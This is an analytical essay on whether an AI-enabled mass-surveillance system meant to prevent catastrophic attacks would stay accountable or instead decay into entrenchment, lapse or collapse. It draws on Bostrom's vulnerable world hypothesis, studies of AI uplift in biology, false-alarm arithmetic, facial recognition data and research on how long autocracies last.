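# Would AI-enabled preventive surveillance stay stable or decay?

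## The proposed system and what would count as stability

A preventive surveillance regime is a system for watching whole populations to stop acts of mass destruction before they happen, together with the institutions that run it. No state operates one today. The idea comes from writers on catastrophic risk, who worry that advances in technology, especially biotechnology, may one day let a few people kill millions. Punishment after such an attack would come too late, so on this view the police would have to find the attackers while they were still preparing. Since nobody knows in advance who the attackers are, the police would have to watch everyone. For most of history, no state could employ enough people to do this, but software that interprets video and speech removes much of that limit.

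Most of the debate is about whether anyone should build such a system. Less of it is about what would happen to the system afterwards, although the case for building it depends on that. The officials in charge might keep doing the job and answering for their mistakes, or they might use the system to keep themselves in power. The system might quietly stop catching anyone, or the government behind it might fall. A society that accepts decades of constant monitoring in return for safety needs some idea of which outcome is likely.

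### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A drawn ball can't be put back, because a technology can't be un-invented.

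The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly that of the world today, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and human motives vary widely. Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident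 that it is false.

He describes several kinds of vulnerability, including some where states gain an incentive to strike first and some where millions of people each do a little harm that adds up. Universal monitoring mainly addresses the kind he labels Type-1, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that individuals or small groups can bring about devastation. He illustrates it with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. Even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated glass,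 people would have kept blowing up cities.

History seems to have taken the safer course by luck. Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The difficulty of making nuclear bomb material protects cities, and nobody arranged that.

The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

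The argument also depends on some people being willing to use such a weapon. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that among billions of people, some will have the necessary hatred, delusion, nihilism or curiosity. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

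He doubts the milder remedies because this group exists. Deterrence wouldn't stop the apocalyptic residual, who would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. Restricting materials works well for weapons-grade uranium, which is very difficult and expensive to produce, but hardly at all for ingredients that are already widely sold when someone discovers they are dangerous. Secrecy delays the danger only until another scientist has the same idea. Screening the staff of certain laboratories could help for the first few years, while a technique still requires expertise, but would help less as the technique gets easier. Ending technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe.

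Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. Reaching the 15% threshold would take more than a thousand attackers if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion. Halving their number changes the outcome only in the fairly narrow range of cases where there were just enough of them to reach the threshold.

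The remaining option is interception. Bostrom pairs it with much stronger global governance, since an attack on everyone else could start in a single country that declined to monitor its citizens.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what thorough interception might look like, Bostrom sketches a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. It works in five steps:

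1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. Wearers may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If the software flags something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex with staff on duty at all hours. There a "freedom officer" watches the video and listens to the audio.
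4. The officer chooses a response. This may be only a question over the audio link, or a request for a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone, and a wearer who refuses to stop after repeated warnings may face arrest.
5. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

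Bostrom writes in a note that he chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have.

In one variant Bostrom mentions, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch each flagged clip with identities removed, and the clip goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. A government could also build the full system and leave it mostly switched off. Encryption would not defeat the full version, because the cameras see whatever the wearer types and reads. He estimates that covering everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

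The system would catch an attacker only if preparing the weapon takes long enough for someone to intervene, is visible, and looks different from innocent activity. Bostrom makes this point too, and thinks that a state that fully used existing technology could already cover a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

Bostrom's sketch covers detection in much more detail than control. Only one sentence deals with monitoring the officers. Elsewhere in the paper he proposes "structured transparency", in which the system can operate only if several independent parties consent, but he leaves the odds of achieving this to further work. He does not settle who would decide what counts as suspicious. His argument supports only suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but the equipment is not limited to those acts. An official with access could change the list of things to look for,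 so that cameras and classifiers used to recognise someone assembling a weapon also recognise someone organising a strike.

### What Bostrom concludes about building it

Bostrom calls the hypothesis a considerable reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true. He declines to give an overall verdict, and he admits to saying "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because he considers them already well known. Critics often take him for a straightforward advocate of mass surveillance. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected to this reading, and the paper supports the objection.

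He does list some dangers. Better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use them to impose its views on everyone. A world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that building one is risky, whatever the builders intend.

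He counters that a reliable system of this kind would take many years to build, while the warning could be very short. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might work out how anyone could use it to kill on a large scale, leaving only days or hours to respond. A state that waits until the danger is clear may therefore not have time to build the system.

A well-meant surveillance project that carries a real risk of ending in totalitarianism could still lower the total risk if it replaces a worse project that would otherwise begin in a crisis. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government designing a surveillance system in that mood would not spend long on safeguards, but one that began in calmer times might.

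This is a serious argument, but it depends on an unproven assumption that a system built in calm times will stay as its designers left it until a crisis comes and throughout it. A frightened public that would tolerate a harsh new system would presumably also tolerate removing the safeguards from an existing one, which takes less time and no new hardware. So building early lowers the risk only if the safeguards are hard to remove under pressure. Bostrom recognizes part of this difficulty in a note, where he concedes that a well-intentioned project may be subverted in its implementation, that design flaws may appear only after a period of normal operation, and that even an uncorrupted system could inspire imitations without democratic safeguards.

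### How large the threat is

None of this matters much unless the world is becoming more vulnerable. In the 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that it was. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, poison or computer hacking, as many people in technology were saying. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could two thousand years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, the heaviest weapons needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

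Hanson also objected to the method. He argued that analysts who look for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers, and that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy.

The missing trend is good evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability but weaker evidence against a sudden one. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Their records would contain no sign of danger until a chemist learned to make oxygen and a hot spark, and then a single blaze could spread across the planet. The rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such discoveries are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing. Past data cannot show which view is right. Evidence about particular technologies can at least show how close a danger is,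 and the technology that worries people most is AI-assisted biology.

In the largest experiment on this, run in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants had the internet, and the other half also had the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Nobody gave either group protocols or told them which materials to use. The main result, the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks, did not differ significantly between the groups (5.2% with AI, 6.6% with the internet alone).

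The smaller results, however, suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

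Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 one OpenAI model already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The reassuring explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire at the bench and cannot easily get from text.

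That explanation has since weakened. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right ingredients for the gene-cloning task and that only 12 of them had succeeded, so poor lab skills looked like the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, from the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts, that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, though this is an upper figure because those 29 may have been the more capable participants anyway. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and the paper found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route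 to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of attacks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026), forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

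Hacking now provides something closer to the trend that Hanson asked for. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Lone operators were attacking many victims at once, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that the company also found five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, and banned accounts. The hacking was theft and espionage, which are far less harmful than mass killing. Anthropic caught these users by monitoring its own service, which is much narrower surveillance than a camera around every neck.

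All this falls well short of a Type-1 vulnerability, but it suggests that one of the barriers, expertise, is getting lower. People who work on AI policy still consider surveillance an option for that reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists it as a possible defence in a world where many people have access to powerful AI, and describes how to design it with minimal risk of abuse as an unsolved problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and warns that AI that helps governments analyse vast amounts of data could also enable social control.

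### Four outcomes

If a government builds the system, "stable" could mean that the rulers stay in power, that the system keeps preventing attacks, or that the public can still correct it. A dictatorship that uses the tags to stay in power for three centuries is very stable in the first sense but a disaster in the third. Four outcomes distinguish these meanings.

Accountable operation means the system does its stated job, and outsiders can find out about misuse, punish it, and change or end the system. Entrenchment means those who control the system use it to keep power, and ordinary means such as elections, courts and dismissal can no longer remove them. Lapse means the institution survives but no longer prevents what its founders built it to prevent. Collapse means the regime running the system loses power or dissolves.

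| Outcome | Does the regime survive? | Does it still prevent mass destruction? | Can outsiders correct or end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entrenchment | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Lapse | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Collapse | No | Only if a successor keeps the system running | Depends on the successor |

Entrenchment and lapse can occur together. If rulers assign analysts to watch critics and rivals, fewer are left to look for plotters, and the public may then live under a dictatorship without being protected. The surveillance could also outlast a collapse, since whoever takes over would inherit the cameras, software and stored recordings.

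Lapse is the hardest of the four to notice, because a year without an attack looks the same whether the system worked or nobody tried. Performance could decline for a long time before anyone found out. Even a 1% failure rate would be far too high for the worst weapons. If 8,000 people would use a black-ball weapon, 80 of them would get through.

### Putting the outcomes in yearly terms

Whether a system lasts depends on small chances that recur every year, as two calculations show. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic clear and are not estimates of any real system.

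As a first illustration, suppose the system has the same chance h of failing every year, whatever happened the year before. Its chance of lasting n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ must equal 0.9, so h must be about 0.001, or 0.1% a year. A yearly risk of 1% would leave only a 37% chance of lasting that long. If failure includes entrenchment, lapse and collapse, their combined risk must stay within the 0.1%.

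That calculation treats failure as final. Countries do sometimes recover from bad government, so the second illustration lets the system move both ways. Call the yearly chance that an accountable system becomes entrenched the capture rate, c, and the yearly chance that an entrenched one becomes accountable again the recovery rate, r. Leave collapse aside. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time spent accountable, multiplied by c, equals the share spent entrenched, multiplied by r. Since the two shares add up to one,

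share of time accountable = r / (c + r).

If the capture rate c is 1% a year and the recovery rate r is 5%, an accountable period lasts 100 years on average and an entrenched one lasts 20, so the system is accountable 83% of the time. Suppose surveillance makes entrenched rulers much harder to remove and cuts r to 0.1%. An entrenched period then lasts 1,000 years on average, and the accountable share drops to 9%, even though capture is no more likely. To restore the 83% share at that recovery rate, c would have to fall to 0.02% a year, or one capture per 5,000 years of accountable rule.

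There is good reason to worry about r in particular, because recovery from entrenchment usually needs people to organise, leak documents, shelter one another or refuse orders, and a system that monitors everything people do would detect all of these. Safeguards mostly aim to reduce c. A design could therefore have excellent safeguards against capture and still leave a society worse off in the long run, if the rare capture lasts for centuries.

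The decline would also be slow. With c at 1% and r at 0.1%, a system that starts out accountable has a 61% chance of being accountable after 50 years and a 39% chance after 100, so a good record over the first few decades would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

Real rates would change over time. A crisis could raise the capture rate for a few years, and rulers who survive a decade may have learned how to survive the next. Collapse also overlaps with the return of accountable government, because the fall of an entrenched regime is one way that government returns. The two rates, together with the yearly chances of lapse and collapse, still help to sort the processes that could decide a regime's fate.

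| Process | Bears mainly on | How |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, running costs, fading support | Lapse | Voters and treasuries may starve a system that troubles the innocent and rarely finds a plotter |
| Mass protest | Recovery, collapse | Crowds can remove rulers whom elections no longer reach |
| Coups and defection among staff | Capture, collapse | The people who run the system can seize it or abandon it |
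| Automated watching and enforcement | Capture, recovery | Fewer people are in a position to refuse an order |
| Damage to information, trust and growth | Lapse, collapse | Frightened people tell officials less, and a poorer state can afford less |
| Legal limits | Capture | Independent courts and legislatures can stop misuse early |
| Technical safeguards | Capture | Several parties must agree before anyone can search the data |
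| World scale | Recovery, collapse | No outside state remains to shelter exiles or apply pressure |

Some of these processes have opposing effects. An officer who might help stage a coup might also leak evidence of abuse. Rulers who replace such officers with loyalists or software make their own fall less likely, but they also lower the recovery rate.

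## False alarms, running costs and fading support

A system that watches everyone for a very rare crime will mostly raise alarms about people who have done nothing wrong. Better software reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because plotters are so rare.

### The base rate

Suppose the system screens all 8 billion people on Earth, and one in a million, or 8,000 people, is preparing an attack. Suppose it also catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then raise 7,920 true alarms and about 8 million false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would identify a real plotter.

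Statisticians call the share of plotters in the population the base rate. If p is the base rate, s the share of plotters that the software catches and f the share of innocent people that it flags, then

chance that an alarm is true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are true depends almost entirely on how p compares with f. Here f is a thousand times larger than p, so about one alarm in a thousand is true. Catching 100% of plotters instead of 99% would barely change that share.

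If the screening happens daily and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the false alarms alone takes 1.33 million hours a day, enough to occupy about 167,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the system would need about 277,000 reviewers. The table shows how the figures change with the false-alarm rate.

| Innocent people flagged each day | False alarms a day | Reviewers on shift | True alarms on the first day | Average gap between false alarms for one person |
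|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 1.67 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 167,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 17,000 | 1 in 100 | 27 years |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 1,700 | 1 in 11 | 270 years |

A staff of 167,000 is one reviewer for every 48,000 people, far fewer than the number of police officers in most towns of that size. The labour is affordable, but the public might find the false alarms harder to bear. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be almost three billion a year. An officer would dismiss many of them after glancing at a video, but some would lead to police arriving at someone's door.

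Officers would see the highest share of real alarms on the first day. Once they have caught the plotters who were already active, only new ones remain. If 8,000 new plotters appear each year, that is about 22 a day, and only one alarm in about 370,000 is real. An officer who reviews 48 alarms per shift would meet a real plotter about once in 35 years. It would be very hard to stay alert in that job, and a supervisor might never notice an officer who closed every alarm without looking. The system could stop working in this way even if it kept its budget and staff. Managers could test officers with staged plots, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray screens, but this works only for plots the managers have thought of.

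A second AI model could do the first review instead. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on 99% of the true ones. Human officers then receive 80,000 false alarms a day, which 1,700 officers can handle. But on the first day the second model also dismisses 79 real plotters, so the number who get through rises from 80 to 159. The 99% figure for false alarms is probably optimistic, because two models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. If the first model mistakes a home brewer's equipment for a weapons laboratory, the second may well do the same.

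Repeating the screening daily might catch plotters who were missed at first, depending on why they were missed. If misses were pure chance, a second day would catch 99% of them. But a careful plotter whose work looks like ordinary cooking or gardening would probably look just as innocent on the second day.

### Error rates in practice

The best recent figures on false alarms come from police facial recognition. In London, cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over a year, with ten false alerts in more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The entries in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to 17 confirmed false alerts in about 4.6 million faces between January and mid-October, nearly the same rate. The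 technology has improved a great deal. The South East Londoner reports that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Every alarm can be false even when the false-alarm rate is very low. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, and Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the cameras produced a single alert, which was false. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003%. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the cameras missed them, and the figures can't show which. Despite the poor result, police extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

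Small trials can't establish rates this low. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a Home Office test at a Welsh port that aimed for a false-alert rate of 0.1%, the same as in the example above. The test produced no false alerts in about 7,500 faces, but a system with a true rate of 0.04% would also produce none in about one in 20 trials of that size.

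London's 0.0003% can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the example, because London's figure is for one look at one face and the 0.1% is a daily rate. Software that monitored people all day and made one judgment a minute about each of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0003% per judgment, would produce about 35 million false alarms a day worldwide. To keep the daily rate down to 0.1%, its false-alarm rate per judgment would have to be about a quarter of London's rate per face.

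Preventive surveillance would also have a harder task than facial recognition, which checks faces against a watchlist of people the police are already looking for. London's watchlists in 2026 mostly had between 17,000 and 18,700 names. Nobody has a list of future mass murderers, so the software would have to infer what people intend from what they do, and it would have very few real cases to learn from.

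Even a correct match doesn't mean the person is dangerous. In Brixton on 14 May 2026, all 25 alerts were correct, but officers arrested 15 people and took no action in eight cases. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest. Missing a wanted person is the error that matters most when the aim is to prevent mass destruction, but the published figures leave out these misses because the police cannot count wanted people who walk past unrecognised.

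False alerts may not fall evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the ten in the 2025 report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair for ten cases. But with 8 million false alarms a day, a real imbalance would give some groups a much stronger reason than others to oppose the system.

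### A silent alarm

BioWatch, an American network that samples the air for dangerous germs, is the closest thing to a working alarm for mass destruction. GAO's *BioWatch Technical Capabilities*, a 2015 audit for the US Congress, counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of which came from an attack. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a serious infection. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to check how common this relative was.

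Public health officials worried that after an alarm they might have to close an airport or give medicine to healthy people, and that they would lose credibility if they were wrong. Officials who have dealt with dozens of false alarms may therefore hesitate to act on a real one.

In 2011 and 2012 the programme adopted a stricter cut-off and new genetic tests, and after the last change there were no more alarms through 2014. The new tests may have been better at telling the two bacteria apart, but a stricter cut-off also generally makes a test less sensitive. BioWatch was meant to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, and GAO found that the government could not say with any defined statistical certainty that it would.

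Facial recognition involves the same choice. Operators set a similarity score above which the software reports a match, and they can adjust it to balance false matches against missed ones, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Staff and citizens notice every false alarm, but a missed plotter goes unnoticed until the attack. Managers under pressure will therefore tend to raise this threshold, and each small increase will look like an improvement because it reduces false alarms.

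### The bill

Bostrom's figure of $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output, is what the system's cost might fall to, not an estimate of its cost today. For 8 billion people, the total is $1.12 trillion a year, which is below 1% only if world output exceeds $112 trillion. World output reached roughly that level in the mid-2020s at market exchange rates, so the claim is about right but borderline.

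It is less clear that $140 a year would be enough. That is 38 cents a day for the device, the network, storage, software and staff. Reviewers would take up only about 1% of it, since paying 277,000 of them $40,000 each would cost about $11 billion, or $1.40 for each person monitored.

Storage costs more. One camera recording at a megabit per second, which gives only modest quality, fills about 11 gigabytes a day. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage in the mid-2020s, keeping the last 30 days would cost about $78 a year per person. Keeping only a week would cost $18, but investigators could not look back more than seven days.

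The AI analysis could be the largest expense. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, image or sound. If a model processes 100 tokens for each second of video and audio, continuous monitoring uses about 3.15 billion tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, near the lowest price for capable general-purpose models in 2025, that would cost about $315, more than twice the whole budget. At two cents per million, it would cost about $63.

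Prices for AI have been falling quickly, so $140 is a plausible target. Designers could reach it sooner by putting a small, cheap model on each device and sending only unusual scenes to a better one, but anything the small model failed to flag would then never reach the better one. A treasury looking for savings would find this attractive, along with shorter storage and less frequent checks, and nobody would notice the loss of protection straight away. Frequent checks are expensive. GAO put the cost of BioWatch at $85 million a year with one round of tests a day and $205 million with three.

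Governments are already paying for simpler kinds of monitoring. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the United States plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 AI surveillance towers, mostly along the Mexican border, or about $670,000 per tower. The towers recognise people, animals and vehicles outdoors, which is much easier than recognising what someone is making in a kitchen.

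### Support for a system with nothing to show

If the system works, the attacks it was built to stop never happen. Taxpayers see the cost and the false alarms, but they have to take the benefit on trust. After 20 years without an attack, a politician can cite that record as a reason to cut the budget, and officials can't easily prove that attacks would have happened without the system.

The recent history of US defences against weapons of mass destruction fits this account but doesn't prove it. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* quotes a letter in which congressional leaders cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security had quietly dismantled or cut back several programmes created after the September 11 attacks. In 2026 a spending law closed the department's Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction and spread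 its work among other agencies. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks some of the transfers make sense but expects the work to lose influence in the department because a coordinator now does the job of an assistant secretary.

The administration had asked for the closure, according to Legis1, so it is unclear whether public boredom played a part. The lapse is also only partial. AFCEA reports that the 2027 budget proposal would still fund BioWatch and re-establish a distinct office inside another agency.

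Prevention is hard to advertise, as a defence of the old office published in The Hill illustrates. The writer argues that the office's "quiet investments saved lives", and the main example is a group of Seattle officials who met through BioWatch and were the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. That may well have been valuable, but BioWatch was designed to detect biological attacks, and the writer had no foiled attack to describe.

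Bostrom expects that public alarm after a few spectacular attacks would create support for surveillance. He concedes that without such evidence of the danger, the will to act may never appear. His argument is convincing for the years just after an attack but less so for the decades that follow, because if the system prevents further attacks, the public will no longer have them as reminders of the danger.

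Even a frightened public would tolerate only so many mistakes. With one true alarm in 370,000, officers would have to dismiss all but about one in 3,700 of the false alarms just to get down to Bostrom's hundred innocent prisoners per plotter. Fear also leads governments to build systems hastily. The government set up BioWatch so quickly in 2003 that there was no time to test it properly, and 12 years later GAO still could not establish what the system could detect.

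Officials who want to keep their budget can remind people of the danger by announcing foiled plots. But future plotters can learn what to avoid from a detailed announcement, and outsiders can't check a vague one. These officials also have a reason to count every angry message as a plot.

The other way to keep support is to produce visible results. Policing ordinary crime produces many, whereas BioWatch had no arrests to announce in its first 12 years. The Metropolitan Police has announced 962 arrests in a year, and it says that 85% of Londoners support its use of facial recognition. London police have also credited the technology with record-low murder rates (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*), though murders can fall for many other reasons.

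Surveillance can lose support even when it produces visible results. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), an issue of a surveillance newsletter, reports that the council in Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban licence-plate readers and that Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 cameras. It also mentions four officers who resigned or faced charges for misusing data from such cameras. Misuse may reduce support more than a lack of results does.

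Bostrom suggests that at $140 a person the system would plausibly pay for itself, because many forms of crime could nearly disappear, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. That could be true, but governments would save this money only if officers used the system against ordinary crimes such as burglary, fraud and drug dealing. A government that relied on the savings would have to give the system a much wider job from the start than Bostrom argues for, and officers working on ordinary crime would have less time to look for the rare person building a weapon.

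## How long surveillance-heavy regimes have lasted and what ended them

Several governments have watched their populations very closely, mostly to protect themselves from opponents. Their histories give some idea of how long a preventive surveillance regime might last once its rulers had captured it. They are much less useful for judging how likely capture is, because these governments were autocratic before they built their surveillance.

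### How long autocracies last

The standard data come from *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The paper defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its ruler, as Egypt's did when extremists assassinated president Anwar Sadat and Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle. In Iran in 1979, clerics replaced the Shah's monarchy with a different autocracy, so Iran counts as having had two regimes.

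A regime ends under this definition when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different leadership group replaces it, or when the rulers change the rules enough that a different group can govern.

The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies a 4.8% chance of ending each year if the risk was constant. A direct count gives almost the same rate. Of the 280 regimes, 226 had ended by 2010 and 54 were still in power. Over a combined 4,587 years of rule, that is 4.9% a year.

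The yearly rate at which regimes end depends heavily on who governs. Geddes and colleagues put it at about 2% for monarchies and 13% for military regimes. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) gives average lifespans of 15 years for personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and the security forces, and nearly 24 years for single-party regimes. Dividing one by these lifespans gives yearly rates of roughly 7% and 4%. The averages leave out regimes that were still in power, which makes single-party rule look more fragile than it is, and regimes that lasted under three years, which makes it look more durable.

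Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, separate communist governments from other one-party states. For a typical country in the 1990s, they estimate that the yearly risk of the regime ending was 4.9% under communist governments and 13.6% under other one-party states. They argue that communist regimes last longer because their officials owe their whole position to the regime and have little to gain from its fall. Their estimate for military regimes is 26.7%, twice the figure above, so the results depend on the definitions and decade chosen.

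Regimes that came to power through violent social revolution are the most durable group in these studies. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, extended the list of autocracies back to 1900 and found 20 such regimes among the 355. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for others.

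| Kind of autocracy | Reported figure | Source | Yearly failure rate | Chance of lasting 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1946–2010 | Median of 14 years | Geddes and colleagues | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Military | 13% a year | Geddes and colleagues | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| Personalist | Average of 15 years | Geddes | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Single-party | Average of nearly 24 years | Geddes | 4.2% | 1.4% |
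| Communist | 4.9% a year | Kailitz and Stockemer | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Monarchy | 2% a year | Geddes and colleagues | 2% | 13% |
| Revolutionary | 71% last 30 years | Levitsky and Way | 1.1% | 32% |

The last column is only an illustration, because a regime's risk of failure changes as it ages. Even so, revolutionary regimes failed at about ten times the 0.1% annual rate that would give a regime a 90% chance of lasting a century.

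More than half of the autocracies that fell since 1946 were replaced by another autocracy, so the rate of recovery to democracy is lower than the rate at which autocracies fail. The median unbroken period of autocratic rule, which may include several regimes, lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy. That implies a recovery rate of 2.5% to 3% a year. If an accountable system had a capture rate of 1% a year and recovered at that rate, it would be accountable 71% to 75% of the time.

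Whether democracy follows also depends on how a regime falls. Coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones. Fewer than one in five of these forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the endings that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. The gap may partly reflect that countries where rulers negotiate are better placed for democracy anyway.

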